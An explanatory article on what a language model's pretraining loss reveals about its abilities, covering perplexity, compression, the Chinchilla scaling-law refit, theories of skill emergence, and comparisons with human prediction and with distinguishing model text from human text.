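# What a language model's pretraining loss says about its abilities

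## What pretraining loss measures and what it would mean to interpret it

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers adjust the program's parameters (internal numbers, of which large models have billions) so that it predicts a very large collection of text as well as possible. The loss guides this adjustment, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that people actually wrote.

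Developers can often predict a model's pretraining loss before a training run begins, at least when the run is not too much larger than earlier ones. Interpreting the loss is harder, because a loss of 2.0 has an exact mathematical meaning but there is no agreed rule for inferring from it what the model can do.

### From next-token prediction to a loss

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a 96-gigabyte web dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.2 bytes per token (a character of plain English text takes one byte). The tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and at every position in a text the model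 assigns each of them a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

To score the model, one takes the probability that it gave to the token that really came next, takes the natural logarithm and reverses the sign. The loss is the average of this over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. This loss is called cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 10% and 5%. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 2.0 nats per token. The loss would be 0 for a model that was always certain and always right, and 10.8 for one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

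Loss should be measured on text that is new to the model, since a model can score well on a passage it has memorised. Kaplan's team therefore held back 660 million tokens as a test set. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the training loss instead, because a model that sees each passage only once is processing new text at every step. With either method, some of the text may still not be new, because the web contains many copies. When Hoffmann's team compared its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla with an older model, Gopher, it warned that Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text and so might have seen more of the test passages.

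### Perplexity, bits per byte and the tokenizer

Papers report this loss in several forms. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of 7.4, which means that on average the model does as well as if it were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so 2.0 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token. If the average token is 4 bytes long, that is 0.72 bits per byte.

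Converting to bits per byte matters most when the models being compared have different tokenizers. A tokenizer that averages 4 bytes per token cuts a 4,000-byte passage into 1,000 tokens, so a model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token has a total loss of 2,000 nats. A tokenizer that averages 5 bytes per token cuts the same passage into 800 tokens. A second model that uses this tokenizer and predicts the passage equally well overall also has a total loss of 2,000 nats, but its loss per token is 2.5 nats and its perplexity is 12.2, compared with 7.4 for the first model. Both models have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte.

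Differences of this size occur in practice. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives fitted losses for four openly available models on C4, a public collection of web text. These losses are extrapolated to very long contexts, not measured directly. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Nats per token | Bits per character | Implied characters per token |
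|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.35 | 0.76 | 4.5 |
| OLMo | 2.40 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| Qwen | 2.48 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| DCLM | 2.70 | 0.71 | 5.5 |

DCLM has the worst figure per token and the best per character. Llama leads per token and comes third per character.

Bits per byte corrects for differences in token length, but the tokenizer still matters because it also affects how well a model learns. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) trained small models on the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia file and tested them on the first billion. At 200,000 parameters, a model with a 20,000-token vocabulary did better per byte than one that used single characters, but at 38 million parameters, the single-character model did much better.

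Context length also has to match when comparing losses. A model usually predicts better with more preceding text, so a loss averaged over windows of 1,024 tokens, as in the Kaplan experiments, is not directly comparable with one averaged over much longer windows.

### From one token to a whole page

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and that sum is −L × T by the definition above. So

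P(passage) = exp(−L × T)

For the three tokens in the earlier example, exp(−2.0 × 3) is 0.0025, which is indeed 50% × 10% × 5%.

A page of 500 words is about 700 tokens. A model with a loss of 2.0 per token gives the page a probability of e^−1400, or about 1 in 10^608. A model with a loss of 1.9 gives it a probability of e^−1330. A reduction of only 0.1 per token therefore makes the page e^70, or about 10^30, times as probable. A reduction of 0.01 makes it about 1,100 times as probable.

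The factor of 10^30 applies to one exact wording, and a model can lose a lot of probability on the choice between "large" and "big", so it doesn't imply an enormous difference in ability. The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the better model improved on. A gap of 0.1 per token could mean that the better model gives each of the 700 tokens about 1.1 times the probability, or that the models are identical on 670 tokens and the better one gives ten times the probability to the other 30. The second case is a large gain in knowledge if those 30 tokens are the names, dates and results of calculations on the page, but hardly a gain at all if they are quirks of formatting.

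### Prediction as compression

The loss can also be read exactly as the length of the text after compression with a method called arithmetic coding, using the model's probabilities. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible next token, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the segment of the token that actually occurs, divides that segment in the same way, and repeats this until the text ends. Delétang et al. illustrate this with the word "AIXI", one letter at a time. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to the range from 0 to 0.45. It then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, which leaves the range from 0.09 to 0.36, with a width of 0.27.

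When the text ends, the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole passage. Specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits, so more probable texts get shorter codes. A decoder with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly. With perfect arithmetic, the code's length is within about two bits of the passage's total loss in bits. The page from the previous example, at 2.0 nats per token, would take about 2,020 bits, or 252 bytes, instead of about 2,800 bytes.

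This is 9% of the original size, a realistic figure. Delétang and colleagues compressed the billion-byte Wikipedia file to 8.3% of its size with Chinchilla and 8.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla's result amounts to 0.66 bits per byte. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, however. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original.

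The equivalence is a theorem, so it cannot by itself show whether a model that compresses well is also capable. The same paper notes that, in theory, a good compression rate does not strongly guarantee good generated text. The model always receives the true preceding words when its loss is measured, but it receives its own words when it generates text, so small errors can accumulate.

### The scaling law and its floor

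No model can reach zero loss on real text, because the text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after some phrase, half of all writers continue with "heads" and half with "tails". The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. The irreducible loss is 0.69 of that, and the other 0.51 is excess loss, which a better model could remove. Every measured loss is the sum of these two parts, but the measurement doesn't show how large each part is.

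Researchers have tried to separate them using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and computing power. With ample data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Their formulas fitted well over many orders of magnitude. The formulas had no floor above zero, though the team noted that the curve must flatten before reaching zero.

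Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and put a floor in:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of this kind of text would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

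Chinchilla, for example, has N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. With the exponents at full precision (0.3392 and 0.2849), the size term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.92 nats per token, of which 0.23 is excess. The rounded exponents give 1.94 instead, which is a noticeable error relative to the excess.

The original fit was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 from a published chart by converting each point's colour into a loss, to a precision of about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very little data for their model size and refitted the same formula to the rest. This gave a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, well above the original 1.69. Hoffmann's team confirmed that a setting in the fitting software had made it stop before it reached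 the best solution.

| Chinchilla's predicted loss, nats per token | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for model size | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for training data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Excess over the floor | 0.227 | 0.157 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the excess shrinks by almost a third. When the refit includes the five awkward runs, E rises to 1.89 and Chinchilla's excess drops to about 0.12. Estimates of how much better a model of this text could get therefore vary by a factor of nearly two, depending on the fitting software and on whether five of the 245 data points are included.

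The standard error of 0.03 probably understates the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for versions of the formula that matched the runs at least as well as the standard procedure's own fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, these versions gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure fails to find the best fit. But on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found in tests that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens.

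The formula is still useful for some purposes. Developers mostly want to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. E does not affect the answer, since adding a constant to a curve does not move its minimum, so the best ratio depends only on the other four numbers. The refit puts it at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team actually used for Chinchilla. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found such advice fairly robust to the disputed details. Interpretations that rely on a model's distance from the floor, E, are much less reliable.

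The irreducible loss on a text cannot exceed the best loss anyone has achieved on it, because the length of a model's code for the text is an upper bound on the text's true entropy (Scheibner, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.334 nats per byte (0.48 bits) for the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of recent text, and a fitted irreducible loss of 0.317 nats per byte. If the fitted value is right, only about 5% of the model's loss can still be removed. But the measured loss alone is compatible with a much lower irreducible loss.

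The irreducible loss also differs between collections of text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate one for each collection of text or code in its experiments. Chinchilla's loss is 0.67 bits per byte on general web pages and 0.34 on GitHub code, so a loss value means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on.

### What happens after pretraining

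Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favour those that score highly. Because post-training no longer aims to predict general text, the loss on such text need not fall, and can even rise, while the model becomes far more useful. Methods applied when the model is in use can also improve its abilities without lowering its loss. OpenAI notes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Pretraining loss therefore describes the base model, whereas most people use only the product of the later stages.

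### Ranking, forecasting and meaning

An interpretation of loss could deliver three different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The least demanding interpretation is a ranking: of two models, the one with the lower loss is more able. This works even when the lowest achievable loss is unknown, as long as both models are tested on the same text. Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with about the same amount of computing power, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of The Pile, a varied collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla was better on average, but Gopher did better in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Which model has the lower loss can also depend on the text. Jurassic-1, a larger model from another developer, had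 a higher loss than Chinchilla on most parts of The Pile but a lower one on mathematics exercises and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

Forecasting a model's score on a particular test also requires a curve that links loss to that score, drawn from existing models and still valid for the next one. The scaling law doesn't provide this curve. With the original fit, the formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.05 nats per token below Gopher's, but no one could have derived a gain of 7.6 percentage points on MMLU from that figure alone. The curve has to come from data on the test itself. On some tests, scores stay near chance over a long range of losses and then climb quickly as loss falls further.

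The third thing is a statement of what a model with a given loss on a given text can do in the world. A successful forecast does not provide this. Someone who had predicted Chinchilla's score of 67.6% on multiple-choice questions would have known that it would fall between the average human rater (34.5%) and the average expert (89.8%), but not whether the model could do any part of an expert's job. Answering that would require connecting loss to tasks that matter for their own sake, and then showing that the connection holds for models with other training data and other post-training. OpenAI, which has published loss values for several generations of its models and argues that the measure should be an industry standard, concedes that perplexity "does not directly correspond to a task we care about".

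## Theories of how falling loss produces abilities

A model that learns to add numbers will predict the token after "48 + 35 =" better, and its average loss will fall slightly. Several theories are attempts to work backward from a fall in average loss to the abilities that caused it. They all use excess loss, because only that part of the loss can reflect something the model has yet to learn. They differ mainly in their assumptions about where the excess loss occurs.

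### A guarantee for classification tasks

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves that a low excess loss guarantees good performance on certain classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. To classify a review with a language model, one adds "This movie is" to the end and looks at the probabilities the model gives to next words such as "good" and "boring". A simple classifier multiplies the probability of every word in the vocabulary by a weight (positive for "good", negative for "boring"), adds up the results, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. The theorem covers tasks that such a classifier would solve well if it used the true probabilities with which people continue the text.

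The proof has to connect the model's probabilities with the true ones. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that if the model's excess loss at some position is ε nats, the gaps between its probabilities and the true ones add up to at most √(2ε). If no weight is larger than B, the weighted sum is therefore wrong by at most B√(2ε). But ε is an average over all pretraining text, and the task uses only some of that text. In the worst case the model makes all its errors on the task's texts. If these are a fraction γ of the whole, their excess is ε/γ, which gives

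task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

where τ is the loss the classifier would have with the true probabilities.

This bound is very loose because it allows for the worst case. With the refitted estimate of Chinchilla's excess, 0.157 nats, B = 1, and a task whose texts make up one thousandth of the pretraining text, the square root is 17.7. Under the hinge loss, one of the penalties the theorem allows, a classifier that outputs zero for every review has a loss of 1, so a ceiling of 17.7 is uninformative. The excess would have to fall to 0.000005 nats to bring the term down to 0.1. If the model's errors were spread evenly over all texts, the factor γ would drop out, and the term would be 0.56 at the original excess of 0.157 nats.

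Experiments supported the idea of treating classification as sentence completion. With a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the probabilities of 30 or fewer chosen words were enough to classify 82.6% of film-review sentences correctly, and 85.4% with a prompt added. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4% without the prompt. Saunshi and colleagues also found that task error grew roughly as the square root of the excess loss, as in the formula. The theorem gives only an upper limit on task error for a given loss, so a model with high loss may still do well on the task.

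### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow while some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their model rests on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
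2. Some quanta reduce the average loss more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta help prediction follow a power law, with a few very common quanta and a long tail of rare ones.

Suppose there are only five skills and every token depends on exactly one. The loss on a token is 3 nats if the model lacks that skill and 1 nat if the model has it. The second skill is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on, so in a text of 137 tokens, the skills apply to 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12 tokens.

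| Newest skill | Tokens that need it | Average loss once learned | Loss on addition tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Spelling | 60 | 2.12 | 3.00 |
| Grammar | 30 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Common facts | 20 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Resolving pronouns | 15 | 1.18 | 3.00 |
| Addition | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average loss falls by less and less at each step. The loss on the 12 tokens that need addition stays flat while the average falls from 3.00 to 1.18, then drops all at once. Scores on an addition test would jump at the same point. With thousands of skills, the average looks smooth because each step is too small to see.

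In the general version, the share of tokens that need skill number k is proportional to k^−(α+1). After the model has learned n skills, its excess loss is the combined share of all the rarer skills, which is proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α, the same form as the size term in the scaling law.

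If the theory were exactly right, a model with a loss of 1.39 in this example would always have the same three skills, whatever its size. Loss would rank models correctly by ability, and anyone who knew the list of skills could work out which ones a model had from its loss.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that had the required structure. They trained small networks on a mixture of 500 puzzles, each of which involved determining whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss followed a power law. But loss fell faster with training steps than the theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of about 0.29. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model can predict the exponent for model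 size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

The evidence from real language is weaker. The team measured the loss of several Pythia models, which are openly available and trained on The Pile, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size. More often it fell across several sizes, which the team attributes to tokens that depend on several quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden drops (one quantum) and gradual declines (many quanta) are consistent with it. The team concedes that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sudden drops might be noise because it had only one training run per model size.

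"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the quanta themselves. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by how each would change the model's parameters in training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory implied that group sizes should fall with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, which is within the stated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But on the parity puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave 1.1. That error is larger than the gap between 1.24 and 1.08, so the Pythia result gives the theory little support.

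The assumption that models learn in a common order has better support. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which pairs of models from several families passed a fixed threshold on about 100 tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.86. It was 0.94 between Amber and Pythia-1.4B but 0.72 between Pythia-1.4B and OLMo2-13B. The quantization model predicts a shared order, but one would also arise if models learned easy tasks before hard ones.

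### Skills in combination

Most texts require several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know that "they" refers to the councilmen, so a model that gives the two groups equal probability has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the question of who feared violence. The theory generalises from such cases by assuming that one could add multiple-choice questions to any text, and that the model's average loss on them would closely track its excess loss on ordinary prediction.

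The theory then assumes that each piece of text is produced by drawing k skills at random from a large pool and writing something that takes all k to understand. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the questions in texts that require that skill. If the model gets a question wrong, the error counts against all k of the text's skills, even if only one caused it.

If a model fails on 10% of texts, those errors cannot be concentrated on too many skills, because the links between skills and texts are random. The model therefore can't fail completely at a large group of skills and be perfect at the rest. For k = 8, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have errors in no more than 31% of their texts. For k = 16, the limit is 24%. The theory thus predicts that at equal loss, a model learns more from complex texts, which use more skills each. Arora and Goyal say this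 matches what experts expect, but they knew of no study that had separated texts by quality in this way.

The main result is that a larger model with half the excess loss of a smaller one has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller model has for single skills. In the proof, the test texts are joined in pairs, and a pair counts as failed if the model fails on either half, so the failure rate at most doubles. Because the larger model has half the excess loss, its failure rate on joined texts is at most the smaller model's rate on single texts. Each joined text draws on 2k random skills, which can be treated as k random pairs, so the same theorem applies with pairs of skills in place of single skills. Halving the excess loss again gives the same guarantee for groups of four.

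By the Chinchilla formula, the excess loss roughly halves when model size and data both grow tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computing power. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that has mastered each skill individually after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases in model size and data, to 10 trillion tokens, the model would be proficient at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such groups, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. If the assumptions hold, a model can have abilities that its training data contains no examples of.

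The theory's assumptions are strong, especially the assumption that the links are random. Skills cluster in real text. For example, someone writing about integrals is likely to need algebra too. The theory also depends on excess loss, and estimates of Chinchilla's excess loss differ by nearly a factor of two. In this theory, a factor of two separates competence at single skills from competence at pairs.

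Theories of this kind also differ on whether abilities arrive suddenly. In theories that tie skills directly to texts, competence improves gradually. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead assumes that models build advanced skills from concepts and more basic skills, and derives an abrupt transition in competence.

### Rare tasks and model size

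If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, a small model trained for a long time would be as capable as a large model that reached the same loss sooner. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by examining why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss.

In the Chinchilla scaling law, unlimited data removes the data term but leaves the size term. Under the original fit, a model with 1 billion parameters would still have an excess loss of 0.36 nats after unlimited training, compared with Chinchilla's 0.23. If the formula holds that far, the small model never learns something in the text.

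The team first studied simple networks trained on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. They proved that the best such network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as frequency multiplied by contribution to the task. This resembles the order in the quantization model, except that a rare skill can come before a common one if it helps more each time. Training ten times longer did not help the narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

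The team then trained language models in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the design of OLMo, an openly documented family. The models were trained on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection. The team inserted two tasks into this text that ordinary writing would not contain. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label word that shows whether the first number is smaller, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" means true. In the addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The team kept half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so memorising the training half was not enough to do well.

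The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch (the text processed in one training step) to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones and also succeeded on the test examples. Only the larger models learned the addition rule, and only when the examples were frequent.

The most important result for interpreting loss is in the appendix, where Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so models with equal web-text loss were about equally good at the task. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, and the larger models did better at equal web-text loss, even though they reach a given loss after less text and so had seen fewer examples. Web-text loss was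 therefore a good guide to performance on the task when examples were common, but model size also mattered when they were rare.

The team's explanation is that small models forget. An example of a rare task changes the parameters slightly, and training on other text then overwrites the change before the next example arrives. A large model has already learned most of what the common text can teach it, so that text disturbs it less. Two findings support this:

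- When the team kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in larger groups at longer intervals, the models learned the task less well. A theory in which only frequency matters would not predict this.
- In the model with 20 million parameters, ordinary text pushed the parameters involved in the task in directions that overlapped erratically with the task's own (a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09, where 0 means unrelated). In the 1-billion-parameter model the average overlap was almost exactly zero.

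These models are small by current standards and the tasks are artificial, though the team chose task frequencies similar to those of two tasks that OLMo learns from normal text, one of which is adding numbers below 100. The team did not test larger models, or models trained for much longer than usual for their size, and it doesn't claim that its account fully explains scaling.

### From a loss value to a named ability

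None of these theories can predict the loss at which a model will be able to, for example, find errors in a contract. The quantization model comes closest. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text. This frequency is hard to measure because the same task appears in many different wordings. Even for number comparison and addition, Huang's team could estimate only a lower bound on the frequency in Dolma.

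Even if the frequency of a task's examples were known, the ability would not be visible in the average loss. In the OLMo experiments, one comparison example per batch meant one example in about 4.2 million tokens. A model that guesses between the two labels has a loss of 0.69 nats on the last word, so learning the task perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.00000016 nats, which is too little to detect in a loss curve. If an ability reliably appears at a certain average loss, that is because the model has by then learned many other things that come earlier in the order.

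That order depends on the training text. Huang and colleagues point out that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. The model would then acquire the ability at a higher average loss than before. Researchers can measure the loss at which benchmark scores begin to rise, but these theories give no reason to expect that threshold to stay the same when the training data changes.

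Arora and Goyal's theory treats text as a set of clusters, such as news, science and code, and links competence within each cluster to the excess loss on that cluster. It has a similar gap, because it can't predict how quickly the loss will fall in each cluster and doesn't identify the skills. Two models with the same average loss could have improved on different clusters, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that models with equal loss are known to differ somewhat on language tasks.

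## Comparing a model's loss with human prediction and human text

A loss of 2.0 nats would be easier to interpret with a human baseline for comparison. One option is to measure how well people predict text. Another is to measure how much of a model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it apart from human writing. The choice matters because even small models already predict text better than people do.

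### How well people predict text

To measure how unpredictable English is, Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a subject guess a passage one letter at a time, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. The subject kept guessing until each letter was right. Given the preceding 100 letters each time, the subject guessed 80 out of 100 letters in a biography of Thomas Jefferson correctly on the first try and another 7 on the second.

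Shannon turned these counts into bits by observing that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could use the list to recover every letter. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the text's entropy is at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ bits per letter. Letters guessed on the first try contribute 0.26 bits, those guessed on the second contribute 0.27, and the rarer letters that took more guesses bring the total to about 1.3. He used a separate argument to derive a lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter.

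Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The upper bound on the entropy rate was 1.41 bits at a length of 70 letters, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22.

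Guess numbers leave out how confident the subject was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, dealt with this by having people bet. A subject starts with one unit of money and divides it among the 27 symbols before each letter, and the stake on the correct symbol pays 27 times its value. If the subject has Sₙ units after n letters, the estimate is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ Sₙ bits per letter

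Someone who always spreads the money evenly still has one unit at the end and scores 4.75 bits. A score of 1.3 bits over 75 letters requires a final fortune of about 10^78 units. The share of the money bet on the correct letter corresponds to the probability a model gives that letter, so this score is a cross-entropy loss, like a model's.

Ren and colleagues report that twelve people scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits on a 75-letter passage from the Jefferson biography. Two others scored 1.26 and 1.30 on a longer passage from a psychology book. Chinchilla scored 0.66 bits per byte on Wikipedia, about half the best of these human scores. The comparison is loose because the texts, the alphabets and the amounts of context all differ.

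*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same text. Sixty people guessed the next token in passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and saw the right answer after each guess. They averaged 29% correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which is over a thousand times smaller, scored higher than every participant. Practice helped little. Seven people who each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the team counted only whole words. But that filter also removes many rare names, which models may be better at predicting.

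Accuracy ignores the probabilities of all tokens except the favourite, so the team also tried to estimate human perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. Each of 54 participants saw prompts with two candidates, the true next token and one from GPT-2 small, and chose one of eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%. Because a person's probabilities add up to 1, the probability h(y) of the true token y follows from such comparisons:

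h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. A few likely tokens make up most of it, so the team could estimate it from about ten sampled candidates per prompt. The team pooled the answers, assuming that all participants would give the same probabilities.

Measured human perplexity was higher than that of the GPT-2 models, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Some players found the scoring rule hard to understand, and a person who is bad at expressing confidence as a percentage scores poorly even with a good sense of what comes next. Shlegeris and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that human perplexity is about 12, well below GPT-3's 20.5. They traced the figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. It came from a curve fitted to the ratings of much weaker models and extended far beyond the data.

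### Why better predictors were not better writers

People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though GPT-2 was better at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues' explanation is that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor must give the right probability to all of them.

Suppose ten words would continue a sentence equally well, and a tenth of authors choose each one. A person who assigns 90% probability to one of these words and divides the rest evenly among the other nine has an average loss of 4.06 nats, compared with 2.30 for the best possible predictor. Any word this person might write would be a good choice, so the extra 1.76 nats come entirely from not knowing how often other authors choose each word.

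Predicting web text also rewards knowing names, phrases and formats, possibly more of them than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) mentions this as a possible confounder, and adds that a model could beat people at predicting tokens and still be poor at planning. Someone writing a program or a legal argument has to build on all their own earlier choices, but a model whose loss is being measured is always given the true preceding words.

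A loss equal to the average person's is therefore a poor threshold for human-level work. In 2021 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later worked at Epoch AI (an organisation that studies trends in AI), used such a threshold in a forecast. He extrapolated the falling perplexity of language models until it reached estimates of human perplexity. He later wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that this approach had left out important details, and he used human judgement of finished text instead of human prediction.

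### How much text it takes to tell a model from a person

The new method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, appears in full in Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. The method starts with an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities p of human text and the model's probabilities q. The judge reads a text written by either a human or the model, and at first considers both equally likely.

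Each token changes the odds by the factor p/q. If people continue a certain phrase with "however" 20% of the time and the model gives it 10%, then seeing "however" doubles the odds that a person wrote the text. Other tokens shift the odds the other way. In logarithms the changes add up, so each token contributes ln p − ln q. In human text, the average of −ln q is the model's loss and the average of −ln p is the irreducible loss. The average contribution is therefore

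average of (ln p − ln q) = loss − irreducible loss = excess loss

To reach odds of R to 1, the judge needs a total of ln R, so the expected length of text is about

K ≈ ln R / excess loss

With an excess of 0.05 nats per token and odds of 100 to 1, K is 4.61/0.05, or about 92 tokens (roughly 65 words). A fuller calculation that allows for possible errors by the judge gives 90 tokens. Halving the excess doubles the length. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* derives the same relation by treating the Turing test as a statistical test of two hypotheses.

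The formula uses the evidence in text written by a person, which can be much weaker than the evidence in the model's own text. Suppose a model matches human text perfectly, except that at each token it has a 0.1% chance of producing one no person would write. This adds only 0.001 nats to its loss, so the formula gives a length of about 4,600 tokens. But a judge reading the model's output will find such a token after about 1,000 tokens on average.

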